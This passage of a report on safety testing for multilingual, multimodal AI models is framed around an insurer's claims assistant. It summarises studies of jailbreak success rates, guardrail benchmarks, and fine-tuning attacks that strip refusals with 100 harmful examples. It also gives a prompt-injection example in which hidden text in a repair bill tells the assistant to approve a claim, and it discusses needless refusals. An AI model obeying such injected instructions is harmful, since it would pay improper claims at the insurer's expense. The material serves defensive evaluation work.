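| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 | 43.7 |
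| VLGuard (text and pictures) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 | 43.7 |
| SPA-VL (text and pictures) | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 42.6 |

Training with pictures worked best. It cut the attack success rate by at least three quarters for requests with pictures and by two thirds for requests with speech, although the training examples contained no speech. At least a fifth of the requests that combined all three types of input still got harmful answers.

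Pan and colleagues also calculated how much of the gap to a perfect safety score each repair closed:

share of gap closed = (*S*after − *S*before) / (1 − *S*before)

With VLGuard, the safety score for text with pictures rose from 0.29 to 0.78, closing 69% of the gap to a score of 1. VLGuard closed 57% of the gap for text with speech, 51% for all three inputs together and 48% for text alone.

Since each training set helped most with the kind of input it contained, the team also tried converting the examples into the missing input types. It turned HH-Harmless and VLGuard into four forms each (text, text with a picture, text with speech, and all three) and trained a separate copy of the model on each of the eight sets. Training on the matching form worked only slightly better than training on the original examples, and it closed the smallest share of the gap when requests combined all three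 inputs. Pan and colleagues conclude that harm is harder to recognise in complex combinations, so the same number of examples achieves less. They tested only one small model, but if the insurer's developer turns its typed safety examples into speech, that may not also fix voice messages that come with photos.

None of these tests measured needless refusals. VLGuard raised the refusal rate for harmful requests with pictures from 28% to 72%, so the model may also have begun to refuse more requests about ordinary photos.

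If the trace points to the speech encoder instead, the developer can train the model to represent speech more like the matching text. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found that a closer match can make answers to spoken questions more accurate. The evidence comes from generated English speech and doesn't cover refusals.

### Guardrails that read several input types

A developer can also leave the model as it is and improve the filter. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a guardrail that checks text, pictures, video and audio. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model, on more than 210,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe, with explanations written by larger models. OmniGuard gives a verdict, the type of harm and an explanation.

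The table shows F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter version. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of items it flags that are harmful, and a perfect score is 100.

| | Text | Pictures | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untrained | 67 | 56 | 66 | 55 |
| Trained on labels only | 76 | 74 | 80 | 64 |
| OmniGuard (labels and explanations) | 77 | 75 | 81 | 66 |

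Most of the improvement came from the labels. The explanations mattered more when the harm came from a combination of inputs. Training on labels alone made the filter less accurate on two of three such tests, while OmniGuard improved on all three. But writing an explanation takes time, which is a drawback for live speech.

An independent test was less favourable. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models, including OmniGuard, as guardrails on about 184,000 items from 37 datasets. It scored how well each model caught harmful requests, both ordinary ones and jailbreaks, and how often the model let harmless requests through. A separate reliability score fell whenever a model flagged something with no harmful content, such as a blank picture, a silent recording or a harmless request worded like a typical jailbreak. The table shows selected results, where 100 is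 best.

| Model | Ordinary harm | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 94.8 | 72.4 |
| OmniGuard 7B (built on it) | 73.6 | 60.6 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 79.3 | 67.7 | 94.0 | 88.6 |
| The same, trained as a guardrail | 85.4 | 88.9 | 95.0 | 76.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 61.8 | 33.3 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| The same, trained as a guardrail | 78.7 | 80.8 | 98.5 | 64.7 |
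| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9 | 88.2 | 93.0 | 81.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 98.5 | 92.5 |

OmniGuard had the highest combined score of the dedicated guardrails, at 86.0. Two general models without any guardrail training scored higher, MiMo-V2.5 at 91.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 87.6. OmniGuard caught fewer harmful requests than the model it was built on, but it raised far fewer false alarms.

The two studies report very different scores for that original model. In Zhu and colleagues' test on BeaverTails, a set of text examples, Qwen2.5-Omni had an F1 score of 58 and OmniGuard had 84. In Wang and colleagues' test, the scores were 92 and 91. The teams may have given the original model different instructions or used different parts of the dataset. Some of OmniGuard's reported gain could therefore come from a weak baseline.

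The other two guardrails in the table, which Wang and colleagues trained themselves, had the opposite problem. After training, they caught many more harmful requests but were less reliable. MiniCPM-o flagged none of the silent recordings before training and 96% of them afterwards. The training data for both guardrails also came from the same collection of datasets as the test items, which may have given them an advantage over OmniGuard.

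Nearly all the guardrails did poorly when a harmless text and a harmless picture combined to make a harmful request. OmniGuard caught 8% of these requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 71%. The guardrails did worst on video. When the harmful request came from a video alone, OmniGuard caught 26% of cases and MiMo-V2.5 caught 65%.

### Turning everything into English text

Text filters are the most mature, so a developer can convert other inputs into text before filtering. ECSO does something similar with pictures, and it roughly halved the success rate of picture attacks on MiniCPM-o 2.6. For speech, the filter must handle transcription errors. *AudioGuard* (2026) turned written training examples into speech and back into text so that its filter would learn from realistic errors. The filter classified 90.2% of spoken test items correctly without this step, and the final version reached 93.6%.

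Noise affects transcribers and speech models differently. Billa found that background chatter as loud as the speaker lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative by 10.2 percentage points, while a pipeline with a separate transcriber lost 2.6. Jung and Choi found the opposite in noisy Korean, where a model that took in the sound directly did better than a similar pipeline. The insurer would have to make this comparison in each of its main languages.

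*Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared methods of detecting toxic text on ten benchmarks covering 17 languages. Translating the text and then classifying it usually worked better than using an off-the-shelf classifier on the original, and sometimes better than using a classifier trained specifically for the benchmark. The method is most promising for languages with good machine translation. According to Dan and colleagues, it is prone to errors with dialects and mixed languages.

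Translation can also change how harmful a text seems. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) distinguishes deleted toxicity, where the translation is milder than the original, from added toxicity, where it is harsher. Deleted toxicity could hide a harmful request from the filter, and added toxicity could cause a false alarm. A multilingual filter avoids the need for translation. *CREST* (2025), for example, describes a filter trained on 13 languages, chosen to represent groups of similar languages, and designed to cover 100.

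Errors accumulate when a product combines these steps. Suppose the transcriber preserves the harmful meaning of 95% of spoken Malay requests, the translator preserves it in 95% of those transcripts, and the filter catches 95% of the requests whose meaning survives both steps. The system then catches 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the harmful requests. The insurer would also have two more components to check whenever something went wrong.

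### Testing again after a repair

In regression testing, a developer reruns earlier tests after a change to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. This is especially important for language models, because training on one task can affect others that seem unrelated.

Even harmless training can do this. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. The examples were the same 1,000 harmless questions and answers in nine languages, with a separate copy of each model for each language. They then measured how often the models complied with 440 harmful requests. The table shows compliance rates (%) in English for three of the models.

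| Model | Before | After training in English | In Portuguese | In Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

Gemma became much less safe, while Qwen complied with harmful requests less often, possibly because the training had damaged it more generally. English tests can miss the problem. A larger, 4-billion-parameter Gemma model barely changed in English after training in English, but after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably predict these changes. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the training was fairly aggressive. Gentler training caused smaller but still substantial changes, such as a rise from 30.2% to 44.1% for the smaller Gemma model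 after training in English.

Harmful training data does more damage, and the damage spreads between languages. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on just 100 harmful examples in English. The share of harmful requests that got harmful answers rose in every language they tested:

| | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
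|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (%) | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| After (%) | 50.8 | 50.2 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 42.5 |

The model could still answer ordinary questions in many languages, so a test of its general ability would not have revealed the damage. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer conversations should therefore check the data for harmful examples in every language, and test whether the model still refuses harmful requests in languages the data doesn't include.

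How much to retest depends on the repair. If the insurer changes only a filter, it can test the new version on saved messages and answers. If it retrains the model, every answer may change, so it has to repeat at least the 36,000 tests of its pairwise design, along with its tests for needless refusals. Native speakers would need roughly 200 hours to grade each round, at 15 to 19 hours per language. The insurer could save time by making several repairs before each round, but if something then got worse, it would have to work out which repair caused it.

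### How far a repair spreads

The damage in Poppi and colleagues' experiment spread because the model uses many of the same parameters for safety in different languages. For each language, the team identified the 20% of parameters that mattered most for safety. After the training in English, the English set shared 62% to 91% of its parameters with the sets for the other four languages, compared with 36% for a set based on harmless tasks and 20% by chance. This overlap and the evidence for a shared refusal mechanism suggest that safety improvements should spread across languages too.

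Several results suggest that safety training on some input types carries over, at least partly, to others. Safety training with pictures also made MiniCPM-o 2.6 safer with speech. When Zhu and colleagues left one input type out of OmniGuard's training, its average accuracy on that type was 81.2%, compared with 84.1% when they included it. The Qwen3-Omni guardrail in *Omni-UBench* was trained without video, yet the share of harmful video requests it caught rose from 13% to 46%, although it still missed more than half.

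A developer can also use the shared mechanism directly, by strengthening a model's internal refusal signal while it is answering. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini found in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) that a signal learned only from text also increased refusals of harmful pictures. However, the model could treat the mere presence of a picture as a sign of harm. When they strengthened the signal at one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of safe pictures. They reduced this problem by measuring the model's response to plain coloured images and subtracting it. The corrected method improved safety in all five models tested, with little loss of ordinary ability.

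Repairs may transfer least to the languages that need them most. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) drew its evidence for a shared mechanism mainly from languages in which the models already refused reliably. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Refusal signals from languages with good or partial safety training worked broadly in other languages, but signals from languages with very poor safety did not reliably change refusals in any language. Similar internal patterns did not guarantee similar behaviour. The insurer's developer could therefore begin with typed Malay examples, which are cheaper to produce than recordings, but it would still have to replay the original recording to check whether the repair also worked for speech.

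## What the developer tests and what the buyer must test

A developer can retrain its model and test it again, and all its customers benefit. An insurer that builds a claims assistant on that model can usually change only the instructions, customer records, software tools and filters around it. The developer has never seen these, so it can't test them.

Premise 7 of the argument for a narrower model assumes that the buyer bears much of the testing burden. The buyer's share depends on what the developer's results already cover. To test privacy, for example, the developer can invent a conversation containing a stranger's address and check whether the model reveals it, but only the insurer can find out whether a mistyped claim number makes its own assistant open another customer's file. The developer can also test refusals in Malay, but the insurer knows what its Malay-speaking customers ask.

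### One model in two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, shows how much a product's instructions can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas, first with no instructions, which is how a company building on the model would receive it, and then with the instructions from its own chat app, claude.ai. The model's answers were harmless 94.67% of the time without the instructions and 99.53% with them, so harmful answers were about eleven times as common without them.

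The instructions also changed which model looked safer. Claude Opus 5 gave a larger share of harmless answers than Fable 5.1 without them (96.34%), but a smaller share with them (98.54%). The instructions also raised the share of longer child-safety conversations that Fable 5.1 handled appropriately from 84% to 100%. They made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, raising its refusal rate from zero to 0.34%.

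Neither set of figures describes the claims assistant, because the insurer writes its own instructions. Anthropic also left out the filters it uses in production, so real products may give fewer harmful answers than these tests suggest. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 when tested without instructions came from requests about illegal drugs, which few people will send to an insurer. Anthropic graded strictly and counted as harmful many answers that discouraged drug use but included practical details.

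### Languages and input types in two system cards

Anthropic ran these single-request tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but it reports one score for all seven. If each language had the same number of requests and six of them produced no harmful answers, the seventh could have a harmful answer rate of 7 × 5.33% = 37%. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the combined score doesn't rule it out. An insurer with Korean customers can't tell from this score how well the model did in Korean, and the tests didn't cover Thai or Malay.

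The card describes Claude as multilingual and notes that the quality of its output varies by language. It includes tests of the model's performance on multilingual and multimodal tasks, but its chapter on harmful requests has no section on images. Good results on ordinary tasks are weak evidence that the model will refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, has the opposite gap. Its chapter on model safety has a section on vision but none on languages or audio. OpenAI tested harmful requests that combine text and pictures, and found that Astra generally handled them more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A drop in the hate category was not statistically significant. The typed tests resemble difficult conversations from real use, which probably include many languages, but a buyer can't tell which ones. OpenAI reports on some of its voice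 models separately, as it did for GPT-4o and GPT-Live.

Together, the two cards cover typed requests in seven named languages and requests with pictures, whose language they don't specify. Neither includes results for a picture of Korean text, and their results can't be combined to predict how a model would handle one, because the cards describe different models and use different tests.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A buyer needs the results for the exact model it will use, because a newer version can be less safe on some tests. Without instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33% of the single requests, compared with 3.06% for its predecessor, Fable 5.

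### What AILuminate covers

System cards are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own tests. A shared benchmark such as AILuminate avoids this problem. According to MLCommons, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language, across twelve hazard categories. Developers can't see the private prompts, so they can't train a model on them.

If the private prompts are spread evenly, each hazard category has about 1,000 of them, more than three times the insurer's 300 tests per condition. So if a model has a good result in typed English, the insurer has little reason to repeat that kind of test on the bare model.

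But most of the grades compare a model with a reference system instead of stating a failure rate. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many harmful answers as the reference. If the reference system gave harmful answers 2% of the time, a "Good" model could do so 1% to 3% of the time, and so miss the insurer's 1% target. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, at less than 0.1%. The benchmark also tests only single messages and leaves out hazards that appear only in longer conversations.

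Coverage is much narrower outside typed English. The safety tests use typed text in English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons publishes results in English and French. The jailbreak tests, including those that combine text with a picture, are in English. These jailbreak tests are still a draft. MLCommons runs them only on open-weight models and withholds the models' names, so a buyer can't look up the model it is considering. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the whole family of benchmarks has 59,624 prompts and 477 images, and that 109 models were tested.

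| Published tests | Languages named | Typed text | Text with pictures | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Seven, with one combined score | Yes | No section | No section |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | None | Yes | Yes | No section |
| AILuminate safety | English, French, Chinese | Yes | No | No |
| AILuminate jailbreak (draft) | English | Yes | Yes | No |

The table covers tests of harmful requests. None of its four rows matches the Thai voice messages that an insurer's customers might send.

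MLCommons is working on the gap, and its *Expanding AILuminate* describes a pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and pictures, in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Like the prompts in *Pluralis*, they are written for each culture instead of translated from English, and native speakers check them. MLCommons is also adapting its hazard categories to each region, because people in different places disagree about what is harmful. That makes the tests more realistic but will also make a score in Tamil harder to compare with one in English.

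### What the EU AI Act requires

Developers could close these gaps themselves by publishing their results for each language and input type, but the EU's AI Act does not explicitly require them to.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give this documentation to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Both sets of documents must state which input types the model accepts, but they don't have to list the languages it supports or give separate safety results for each input type. Some open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties.

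Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. Proper evaluation may require testing in several languages, but the article doesn't name any or set a minimum number.

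A company that modifies a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties for the part it changed. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An insurer that fine-tunes a large model on its customers' conversations would use a tiny fraction of that. But Hawkins and colleagues found that even a little harmless training can make a model less safe, so the insurer should retest its fine-tuned model even when it has no developer's duties under these guidelines.

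Other duties depend on what the company uses the system for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not answering questions about car repairs. A company that uses a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company controls the input data, it must also make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

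If the insurer builds a high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name, it counts as the system's provider and takes on heavier duties. It must test the system against metrics it has set in advance, and its training and testing data must reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. This data rule is the closest the Act comes to requiring tests in each language. An insurer would struggle to argue that English data reflects the setting of a pricing system for Slovenian speakers, but the Act leaves the choice of tests to the company.

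The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list. An insurer has to check which date is now in force before planning.

### The New Delhi commitments

A voluntary pledge from the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026, addresses languages more directly. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), participating AI companies made two commitments, separate from the declaration that 89 countries and the EU endorsed. The first covers data on how people use AI at work and in the economy. The second covers multilingual and contextual evaluation, and is meant to produce "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages and cultures.

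*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes this second commitment as a clear but nonbinding requirement for developers to test their models in many languages. The wording that Global Government Forum quotes is weaker. It allows companies "flexibility" in how they evaluate, and they could meet it by helping to build a benchmark, without testing a particular model or publishing the result. The reported terms set no minimum number of languages and don't mention speech or pictures.

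Bhatia and colleagues fear that the pledge could become a box-ticking exercise. They want developers to publish detailed results regularly, and outsiders to run tests that the developers don't control. They also cite a Microsoft Research survey that found some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. A developer that wanted to honour the pledge in such a language would have few benchmarks to test with.

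### Help from outside

Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance on 27 July 2026. Its two parts are the gifts to 18 university labs and the recruitment of outside specialists mentioned earlier. The only gift with a published amount is small, at $25,000 to the University of Washington for Emily Tseng's research group (Pistorius, 2026). If every lab received the same, the total would be $450,000, slightly less than the $464,000 that the insurer's full grid would cost with an agent.

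Because the gifts are unrestricted, the labs can study whatever they choose. Some of the funded work covers attacks on AI systems, and some covers using AI to defend computer networks. The labs' independence makes the research more credible, but it also means nobody has promised results for any particular language. The specialists work on Microsoft's tests, so they may make its products safer for every buyer, but an insurer cannot hire the alliance to test its own assistant.

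An insurer can get more direct help from people who know its customers. Bhatia and colleagues point to Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project created with community health workers in India. The health workers knew which terms people use to ask about their health and how long they like answers to be. The insurer's own claims handlers have the same kind of knowledge about accidents and repairs.

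### Dividing the insurer's tests

The insurer can leave testing for the most severe risks to the developer. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired outside red-teamers to look for ways around its safeguards against cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent more than 6,700. Neither firm got a working attack from the model alone. An insurer lacks the expertise to repeat this and has little reason to, since someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to go through a claims assistant. The insurer can also rely on published results for common harms in typed English, if they come from the exact model it uses. Anthropic ran most of its tests itself, so results that an independent body has confirmed deserve more trust.

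Spot checks are useful where the developer has published a result that is too general. If the combined score for seven languages did hide a harmful answer rate of 37% in Korean, ten Korean requests would produce at least one harmful answer 99% of the time. If the rate were 10%, thirty requests would do so about 96% of the time. To check for failure rates of 10% or more in each of its 84 combinations of language and input type, the insurer could run 30 tests per combination, or 2,520 in total. At two minutes per answer, native speakers could grade them all in 84 hours, without a judge model.

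Public benchmarks can supply some of the prompts, but a model may have been trained on them and learned the expected answers, so the insurer should write some of its own. It also has to run the checks on the finished assistant, with its instructions and filters in place.

The remaining failures depend on the insurer's own business. Suppose they make up three of its ten harm categories: releasing customer data, giving wrong advice about a claim, and approving improper payments. No published test can cover these, because they depend on the insurer's records, policies and payment tools. Similarly, Bhatia and colleagues argue that a general test of a model's Tagalog is not enough if the model gives information on reproductive health in that language. It also needs tests on that subject that reflect conditions in the Philippines.

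A pairwise design for these three categories needs 84 conditions, one for each combination of language and input type, with the three categories rotating among them. At 300 tests per condition, that makes 25,200 tests, which would cost about $46,000 if the assistant carries out tasks and each run costs $1.84.

Including the 2,520 spot checks, the insurer runs 27,720 tests, compared with 36,000 if it tested all ten categories itself. Relying on the developer for most of the harm categories cuts the number of tests by less than a quarter, because the insurer still has to cover every language and input type. Premise 7 is therefore right that the buyer bears much of the burden, at least when its product uses the model's full range.

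Some of these tests concern the tools more than the model. For example, a repair bill could contain hidden text instructing the assistant to approve the claim, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attempts in its automated tests. At that rate, about two in every thousand would succeed. A successful attack would cost the insurer money only if the assistant can approve payments without a person's consent, which the insurer can test once, in any language.

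## Choosing between specialised and general models

So far, the insurer has wanted its assistant to accept typed messages, photos and voice in twelve languages. It could reduce its testing by accepting less, and it might consider a specialised model for that reason. But "specialised" can mean several things:

- a narrow task or subject, such as sorting claims by type
- few input types, such as text only
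- few languages
- a small size, meaning a few billion parameters instead of hundreds of billions.

Restricting the languages or input types reduces the number of conditions to test. Narrowing the task reduces it only if some kinds of harm become impossible, and choosing a smaller model does not reduce it by itself. MiniCPM-o 2.6, for example, is small but accepts text, pictures and speech, and it was least safe when requests combined them. The insurer could skip tests on subjects where a small model has too little information to be harmful, but it would still have to run the other tests in every language and input type that customers can use.

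### Four designs for the claims assistant

The insurer could build its assistant in four ways:

- An open general model accepts every language and input type that the insurer's customers might want to use.
- A restricted general model is the same model in an application that blocks what the insurer doesn't need. The application might have no microphone button, reject audio files, and pass messages in Thai to a human agent.
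- A chain uses several single-purpose models in turn. A transcriber turns voice into text, a photo reader turns pictures into text, and a text model writes the reply.
- A fine-tuned small model is an open model that the insurer trains further on its own claims.

Real products often mix these designs. For example, the text model in a chain can itself be small and fine-tuned.

### Fewer inputs, fewer tests

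At 300 tests per condition and with ten harm categories, the range of the assistant makes a large difference:

| Range | Conditions | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text in three languages | 3 × 1 × 10 = 30 | 9,000 |
| Text and photos in three languages | 3 × 3 × 10 = 90 | 27,000 |
| Text, photos and voice in twelve languages | 12 × 7 × 10 = 840 | 252,000 |

If the insurer accepts only text and photos in three languages, it needs almost 90% fewer tests and native speakers of three languages instead of twelve. Premise 1, that each added language or modality multiplies the test conditions, is therefore a good reason to build a narrower product. It is a much weaker reason to buy a narrower model, because the number of conditions depends on what the product accepts. If the product doesn't accept voice messages, a general model doesn't need to be tested with them.

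The insurer still has to test the block itself. Blocking audio files is simple, because ordinary code can check the file type. Blocking languages is harder, because a program that identifies them can make mistakes with short or mixed messages, and a photo can show a document in any language. Suppose the insurer sends 300 typed messages and 300 photos in each of the nine blocked languages. This adds 5,400 tests, bringing the total to 32,400, and the insurer still saves 98% of what it would save if nobody ever used a blocked language. The extra tests also take little work, because a program can check whether a message reached the model.

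If 1% of harmful Thai requests got past the block and the model answered 10% of those harmfully, about one harmful Thai request in a thousand would succeed. Someone who looked for gaps would succeed more often. A model fine-tuned on three languages needs the same block, because the model it came from probably learned many more.

Blocking inputs also leaves the model's knowledge intact. *No More, No Less* (2026) points out that giving a language model less information in its prompt doesn't remove unneeded knowledge from its parameters, and that running a separate model for each user would cost too much. It proposes models that can switch off part of their own computation for one request and restore it for the next. Until such models are available, a customer who types in English can still ask the claims assistant about things unrelated to insurance. The insurer must either filter these requests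 or rely on the developer's safety training.

### What a chain adds

Premises 2 and 3 concern safe behaviour that fails to carry over to another type of input or to a combination of types. A chain avoids part of this problem because its text model never receives sound or pictures. The insurer instead has to check whether converting a message into text preserves its meaning.

For all twelve languages and seven input combinations, a chain might need these tests:

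| What the insurer tests | Calculation | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text model, in every language and harm category | 12 × 10 × 300 | 36,000 |
| Transcriber and photo reader, in every language | 2 × 12 × 300 | 7,200 |
| Whole chain, with photos, voice or both | 12 × 6 × 300 | 21,600 |
| Total | | 64,800 |

The last group tests the connections between the models. It covers each language with each of the six input combinations that include a photo or voice, and rotates the ten harm categories among the tests. All the groups together take about a quarter of the 252,000 tests in the full grid. With only text and photos in three languages, the same plan takes 9,000 + 900 + 1,800 = 11,700 tests instead of 27,000. But the pairwise design for a general model takes 36,000 tests for the full range, so a chain saves tests only if the insurer would otherwise run the full grid.

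A chain is also easier to update. If the insurer replaces the transcriber, it has to repeat 3,600 tests of the transcriber and the 14,400 whole-chain tests that include voice. The 36,000 tests of the text model remain valid. Billa also lists modularity, cost and robustness as benefits of a chain for tasks where the words carry all the necessary information.

A system that chains specialised models is weakest where one model passes its output to the next. Jung and Choi found that transcription errors in Korean caused a similar relative loss of accuracy whether the language model that received the transcript was strong or weak. Buying a better text model would therefore probably not make up for a poor transcriber.

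A model that takes in sound directly makes different mistakes. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples from noisy recordings in which a speech model interpreted the request correctly although the transcript was badly wrong. In another example, the speech model identified the right action but replaced "rap" with "rock", while the chain got both the transcript and the request right. These are only a few selected examples. For an insurer, a wrong claim number can matter more than a slightly misunderstood sentence, and staff can use a written transcript to find out later where the number went wrong.

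Losing the caller's tone of voice could matter if the caller is injured or distressed. It may matter less than it seems, though, because Billa found that current speech models retain information about how something was said but fail to use it. If later models learn to use it, the case for a chain will weaken.

### Narrow tasks are easier to specify

Premise 4 is that developers must check their graders in each language and modality. A narrow task can remove much of this work if the model can only choose from a fixed set of answers. Suppose a model sorts each new claim into one of 40 types and can output nothing else. It can't explain how to forge a repair bill, in any language. It can still choose the wrong type or treat some customers unfairly, but testers know the right answer to each example in advance, so a program can grade its answers.

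*Domain-Adaptive Small Language Models for Structured Tax Code Prediction* (2025) describes a model of this kind. The software restricts the model's output to codes with a valid structure, although a code may still be wrong. Small models are often good at such tasks. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that teams who replaced a small fine-tuned classifier with a prompted frontier model often ended up with a less accurate, slower and more expensive system.

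This is the best argument for a specialised model, but it applies to only part of the claims assistant's work. The assistant also has to hold a conversation, and a customer who starts by reporting a dented door may go on to mention neck pain or ask whether to sue the other driver. *RADE* (2026) warns that a model that is excellent within its subject can be brittle just outside it. It recommends defining where the small model can be trusted, monitoring for requests that drift outside that area, and passing them to a broader model or a person. The insurer would then have to test whether the small model hands over the right conversations.

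*Security practices in AI development* (2025) calls aligning a small model adapted to one subject "arguably more manageable" than aligning a large general model. But the comparisons it cites in favour of small models concern cost and accuracy, so they don't show that small models are easier to make safe.

Narrow answers can also cause a judge model to make mistakes. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned models on questions answered with a single letter or with yes or no. Some of these models then answered harmful requests with a single letter too, and the judge model marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. An insurer that relied on such a judge might spend weeks repairing a safety problem that its model doesn't have.

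### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Fine-tuning a model on claims could weaken its refusals, as training on harmless data did to some of the models Hawkins and colleagues tested. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in four small open models. They trained each model for one pass through a set of harmless examples from one field, then measured how often it refused harmful requests from seven test sets. The table shows the average refusal rate before training and the change in percentage points afterwards. "General" means a broad collection of everyday instructions.

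| Model | Before (%) | Maths | Code | General | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the sixteen fine-tuned models refused less often than before. The size of the drop depended on the model as well as the field. Training on code barely changed Qwen3's refusal rate but reduced Llama 3.2's from 78% to 14%. The insurer therefore can't tell from its training data alone how much safety its model will lose.

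Seth and colleagues also describe a lending assistant trained on 1,035 loan decisions. After training, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, so a general benchmark would have raised little concern. On requests designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages look like 16 and 23 out of 24 requests, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The model already gave such answers often before training, which the general benchmark didn't show either. After the best combination of repairs, the share was still 83.3%.

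A medical assistant trained on 8,000 consultations lost more of its general safety. Its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions barely changed. The best repair took about four seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0%. Another repair, applied at full strength, lowered it to 13.5%. Seth and colleagues work at Lexsi Labs, which sells commercial licences for the repair software they used, so the company benefits if buyers worry about this problem.

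Similarly, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that attacks succeeded more often against two older models, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, after they were trained on harmless maths, sentiment or code examples. *DataRx* (2026) argues that an earlier study underestimated the risk when it concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to make a model harmful by accident. The choice of examples also matters. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), earlier researchers degraded a model's safety by selecting harmless examples whose internal representations resembled those of harmful ones.

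Vishnubhotla and colleagues found much less damage. They trained four models on five harmless datasets, with four settings for each, and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data, then less common. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, and Qwen3 4B was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, ended up less safe on average.

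Part of the disagreement may come from when and what each group measured. Seth and colleagues stopped after one pass, about when Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the most damage. Seth and colleagues also counted refusals rather than harmful answers, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the two measures could support different conclusions about the same model. An insurer should therefore measure both refusals and harmful answers, before and after fine-tuning. It also has to test in every language the model supports, because the damage can spread between languages.

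### Models that other people have fine-tuned

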